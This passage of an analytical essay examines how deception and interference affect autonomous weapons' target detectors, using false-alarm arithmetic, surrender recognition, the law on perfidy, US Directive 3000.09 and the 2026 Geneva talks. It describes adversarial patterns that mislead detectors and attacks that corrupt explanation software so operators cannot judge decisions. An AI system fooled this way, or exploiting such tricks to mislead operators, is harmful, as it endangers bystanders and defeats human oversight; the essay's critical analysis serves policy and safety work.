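That holds only if the weapon's owner accepts the loss. An owner who wants to find 9.5 targets again could search 1,900 people of the same mix, which would put about 19 bystanders in danger instead of 10. The other option is to lower the confidence threshold. The number of false alarms this adds depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of targets and bystanders follow bell curves of equal width, and that interference lowers only the targets' scores:

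| Situation | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Interference, same threshold | 5 | 9.9 | 66% |
| Threshold lowered to find 80% of targets | 8 | 68 | 89% |
| Threshold lowered to find 95% of targets | 9.5 | 245 | 96% |

To regain its original sensitivity, this detector would have to flag a quarter of all the bystanders.

Deception can also raise the false alarm rate directly, the effect that worries Amoroso and colleagues. If a trick doubled the rate to 2%, the weapon would flag 19.8 bystanders while still finding 95% of its targets.

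The example assumes that every flag leads to a strike and that the detector checks each person only once. A weapon that circles over a crowd checks the same people repeatedly. If it fired after any single flag and the checks were independent, ten checks would raise the false alarm rate per person from 1% to nearly 10%.

The most important assumption is that only one person in a hundred is a target. If 900 of the 1,000 objects in view were instead military vehicles, the original detector would flag 855 of them and one other object, so about 0.1% of its flags would be wrong. Halving its sensitivity would raise this only to 0.2%. Among the original thousand people, even a detector with a tenth as many false alarms would be wrong in 9% of its flags. Keeping the weapon away from civilians therefore helps more than greatly improving the detector, which is a strong argument for narrow conditions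 of use.

A human who checks each flag can help too. If an operator rejects nine out of ten wrong flags and approves all the right ones, one bystander is in danger instead of ten. But at the lowest threshold, the operator has about 255 flags to check instead of 19, and would wrongly approve about 25 even if equally careful.

Human checks also work better against some kinds of interference than others. A computed pattern that misleads a detector rarely misleads a person, so the operator may spot the mistake at once. Smoke or a dirty lens spoils the picture for both the detector and the operator. Amoroso and colleagues add that an attacker can disturb the software that explains a machine's choices. In one experiment, a system labelled an altered picture of a truck correctly but based its explanation entirely on the cloudy sky, so an operator couldn't have used the explanation to judge the decision.

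### What does a blinded weapon do?

A weapon that loses sight of its target can abort, circle and wait, or strike the target's last known position.

Aborting is usually safest for people nearby, but a missile or drone in flight still has to come down somewhere with its explosives. The ICRC wants any weapon that its user can't switch off in time to have a mechanism that destroys or disarms it, and a backup in case that mechanism fails.

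A weapon that circles gets another chance to find its target, but the situation on the ground may change in the meantime. For example, a road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees half an hour later.

Striking the last known position makes some sense against a bunker, which can't move, though people may have walked up to it in the meantime. It is reckless against a vehicle, because the weapon would hit anyone who had since reached the old position. A truck travelling at 36 km/h covers 200 m in 20 seconds, so after that time it could be anywhere within 200 m of its last known position, an area of about 12.6 hectares.

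Directive 3000.09 requires US weapons to break off an attack or ask an operator before continuing if they can't complete it within the intended time, area and other limits. If jamming has cut the radio link, the weapon can't reach an operator and must break off. The directive doesn't show what weapons do in combat, and little is public about what newer drones do by default. A capable AI model won't necessarily stop when it can't see clearly, since four of the five models in the RoboSpoof experiment almost always went ahead with blurred images.

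Rules that make a weapon abort when it can't see also work only if the weapon detects the problem. A deceptive pattern leaves the picture sharp, so it doesn't trigger an abort.

### Surrender, wounds and emblems

In the example, a miss let a target escape. A weapon that attacks people must also recognise reasons not to fire, and if it misses one, it kills someone it should have spared. The laws of war protect anyone out of combat, including wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Suppose a weapon recognises 90% of surrendering soldiers in good conditions, and interference halves this to 45%. Out of ten surrendering soldiers, it would attack one in good conditions and five or six under interference.

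The signs that protect people from attack, such as a raised arm or a red cross, are also smaller than the people or vehicles that carry them. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels from earlier examples, a raised arm 10 cm thick is 2 pixels wide at 50 m. A red cross 1 m across is 5 pixels wide at 200 m, and each of its bars is less than 2 pixels wide. A slight blur can erase the arm or the cross while the soldier or the ambulance is still easy to detect. Interference meant to protect soldiers from a weapon could therefore make it more dangerous to those who want to surrender.

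Even a sharp picture can leave a soldier's intent uncertain, because the same gesture can mean different things. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier about to put down a rifle and raise both hands. In sensor data, this soldier may look much like one preparing to shoot. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help.

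The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Using many weapons that can't recognise surrender might amount to "denial of quarter", the crime of fighting so that nobody survives.

Human soldiers also miss signs of surrender. Amoroso and colleagues mention the suggestion that machines may one day match or outperform competent, conscientious soldiers on average. They reply that a good average doesn't rule out disastrous errors in situations the designers didn't foresee. Interference strengthens their reply, because an enemy can create such situations deliberately.

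### What the law asks of the person who launches the weapon

The principle of distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rules on precautions require them to do everything feasible to verify a target, to keep harm to civilians as low as they can, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. These duties fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine.

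The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know who or what will trigger it. In the ICRC's view, that person must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This includes understanding how the weapon reacts to deception. The ICRC compares this to using a laser-guided bomb, which requires knowing how a smoke screen affects the guidance. Launching a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is, like firing blind, an indiscriminate attack.

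An enemy's disguise is therefore a poor excuse if the commander could have foreseen its effect. This gives the hopeful view some legal support, because a known weakness can make a weapon unlawful to use in a particular place. But this protection depends on commanders knowing about the weakness and obeying the law.

The risk also depends on the type of target. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that are military only because of their current use. A weapon designed to detect a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one designed to detect ordinary trucks carrying soldiers may attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to normal service.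 A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't in the case of the milk trucks full of fuel.

### Camouflage or perfidy?

The law also binds people who deceive the weapon. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by gaining and then betraying their trust in a protection under the laws of war. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire, but pretending to be wounded or a civilian in order to attack also counts. A separate rule forbids misusing the red cross emblem, even if nobody gets hurt.

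Stripes, tyres, nets and inflatable tanks are therefore lawful, and so is a computed pattern that only hides a tank. Dazzling a camera is also lawful in principle. A treaty bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but the ICRC notes that this ban hasn't hindered the development of lasers for use against equipment. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck is forbidden, whether the cross is meant for a pilot or a detector.

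The law is less clear when a trick misleads only a machine. A pattern that means nothing to people might make a detector classify a tank as an ambulance. If the tank then attacks, lawyers could disagree about whether its crew betrayed anyone's trust, since no person thought they saw an ambulance. The harm to others would be much the same as with a painted cross. An army whose weapons kept sparing tanks they had classified as ambulances would be tempted to make them ignore that classification, and real ambulances would lose their protection.

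Ukrainian drone commanders say the Russians have hidden fuel in a milk truck. This probably isn't perfidy, because driving the truck doesn't kill or capture anyone, but it still puts the drivers of real milk trucks at risk.

### What the Pentagon asks for

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The military must design AI-enabled weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Before a weapon enters service, the military must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if unwanted behaviour appears.

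Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. Some supervised weapons, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, don't need this approval. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

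Paul Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version of the directive required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, which was stricter than the current version's "sufficient confidence". But the geographic limit on attacks is new. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urges the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

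To be 95% sure that one kind of disguise causes an autonomous weapon to make a wrong strike less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Those trials cover only one set of conditions, and an enemy will look for disguises and conditions that the testers left out. DARPA's statement that the operational risks are largely unknown suggests that much of this testing remains to be done.

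US policy is also changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the 2023 directive may no longer be the latest version.

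### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules for autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC's working paper describes the July draft, which had three clauses that bear directly on interference. They prohibited the use of weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit, required tests in realistic and varied surroundings, and required weapons to identify their targets predictably and reliably enough. The draft didn't ban weapons that target people, and it no longer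 limited attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted both the ban and the limit added.

The review conference in November had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describe these positions:

| State or organisation | Position |
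|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing without human control |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France | Negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it binds states |
| United States | Existing law provides a framework; talk for five years about a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No public position beforehand, but earlier resistance to binding rules |
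| Israel | Existing law is sufficient |
| ICRC | Existing law doesn't deal sufficiently with the specific risks; adopt binding rules |

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week. After an all-night session, the conference agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that states must also do this by consensus.

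Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

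So far, the talks have produced no new rule requiring armies to test their weapons against deception. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the ICRC argues that a rigorous review should rule out unpredictable weapons. But states disagree about what existing law requires, and each carries out its own reviews.

### Where the three views part

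Nobody in this debate claims that machine recognition is robust. The hopeful view mainly concerns targets that a weapon misses, while Amoroso and colleagues are concerned with people it strikes by mistake. Both can be right about the same weapon, but they disagree about the consequences, which depend largely on what armies do when their weapons start to miss.

Cheap countermeasures such as paint protect everyone if commanders stop using the weapons they defeat. But if commanders respond by lowering the recognition threshold, sending more weapons or widening the description of a target, the people who use the paint gain a little protection and bystanders face more danger. The war in Ukraine suggests the second outcome is more likely, because both sides have responded to countermeasures by adapting their machines instead of abandoning them.

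A second disagreement is about how much testing can reveal. The Pentagon's approach relies on testers to anticipate an enemy's tricks well enough, and to reprogram the weapon when they have missed one. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that testers can do this, because a system that behaved predictably in every test may stop doing so under attack. Testing is convincing for known conditions such as fog, smoke or common camouflage, but much less so against an opponent who has captured the weapon and can experiment on it in private.

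Weapons that defend a ship against missiles cause little dispute. Amoroso and colleagues consider such purely defensive systems unproblematic, the Pentagon exempts them from senior review if a person supervises them, and the ICRC would allow them within limits. The main disagreement is over weapons that target people, or ordinary vehicles among civilians. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that target people and confine all others to targets that are military by nature, whereas Directive 3000.09 allows either kind once senior officials approve it. The example of the thousand people supports the ICRC's position, because the detector flagged more bystanders than targets even without interference.
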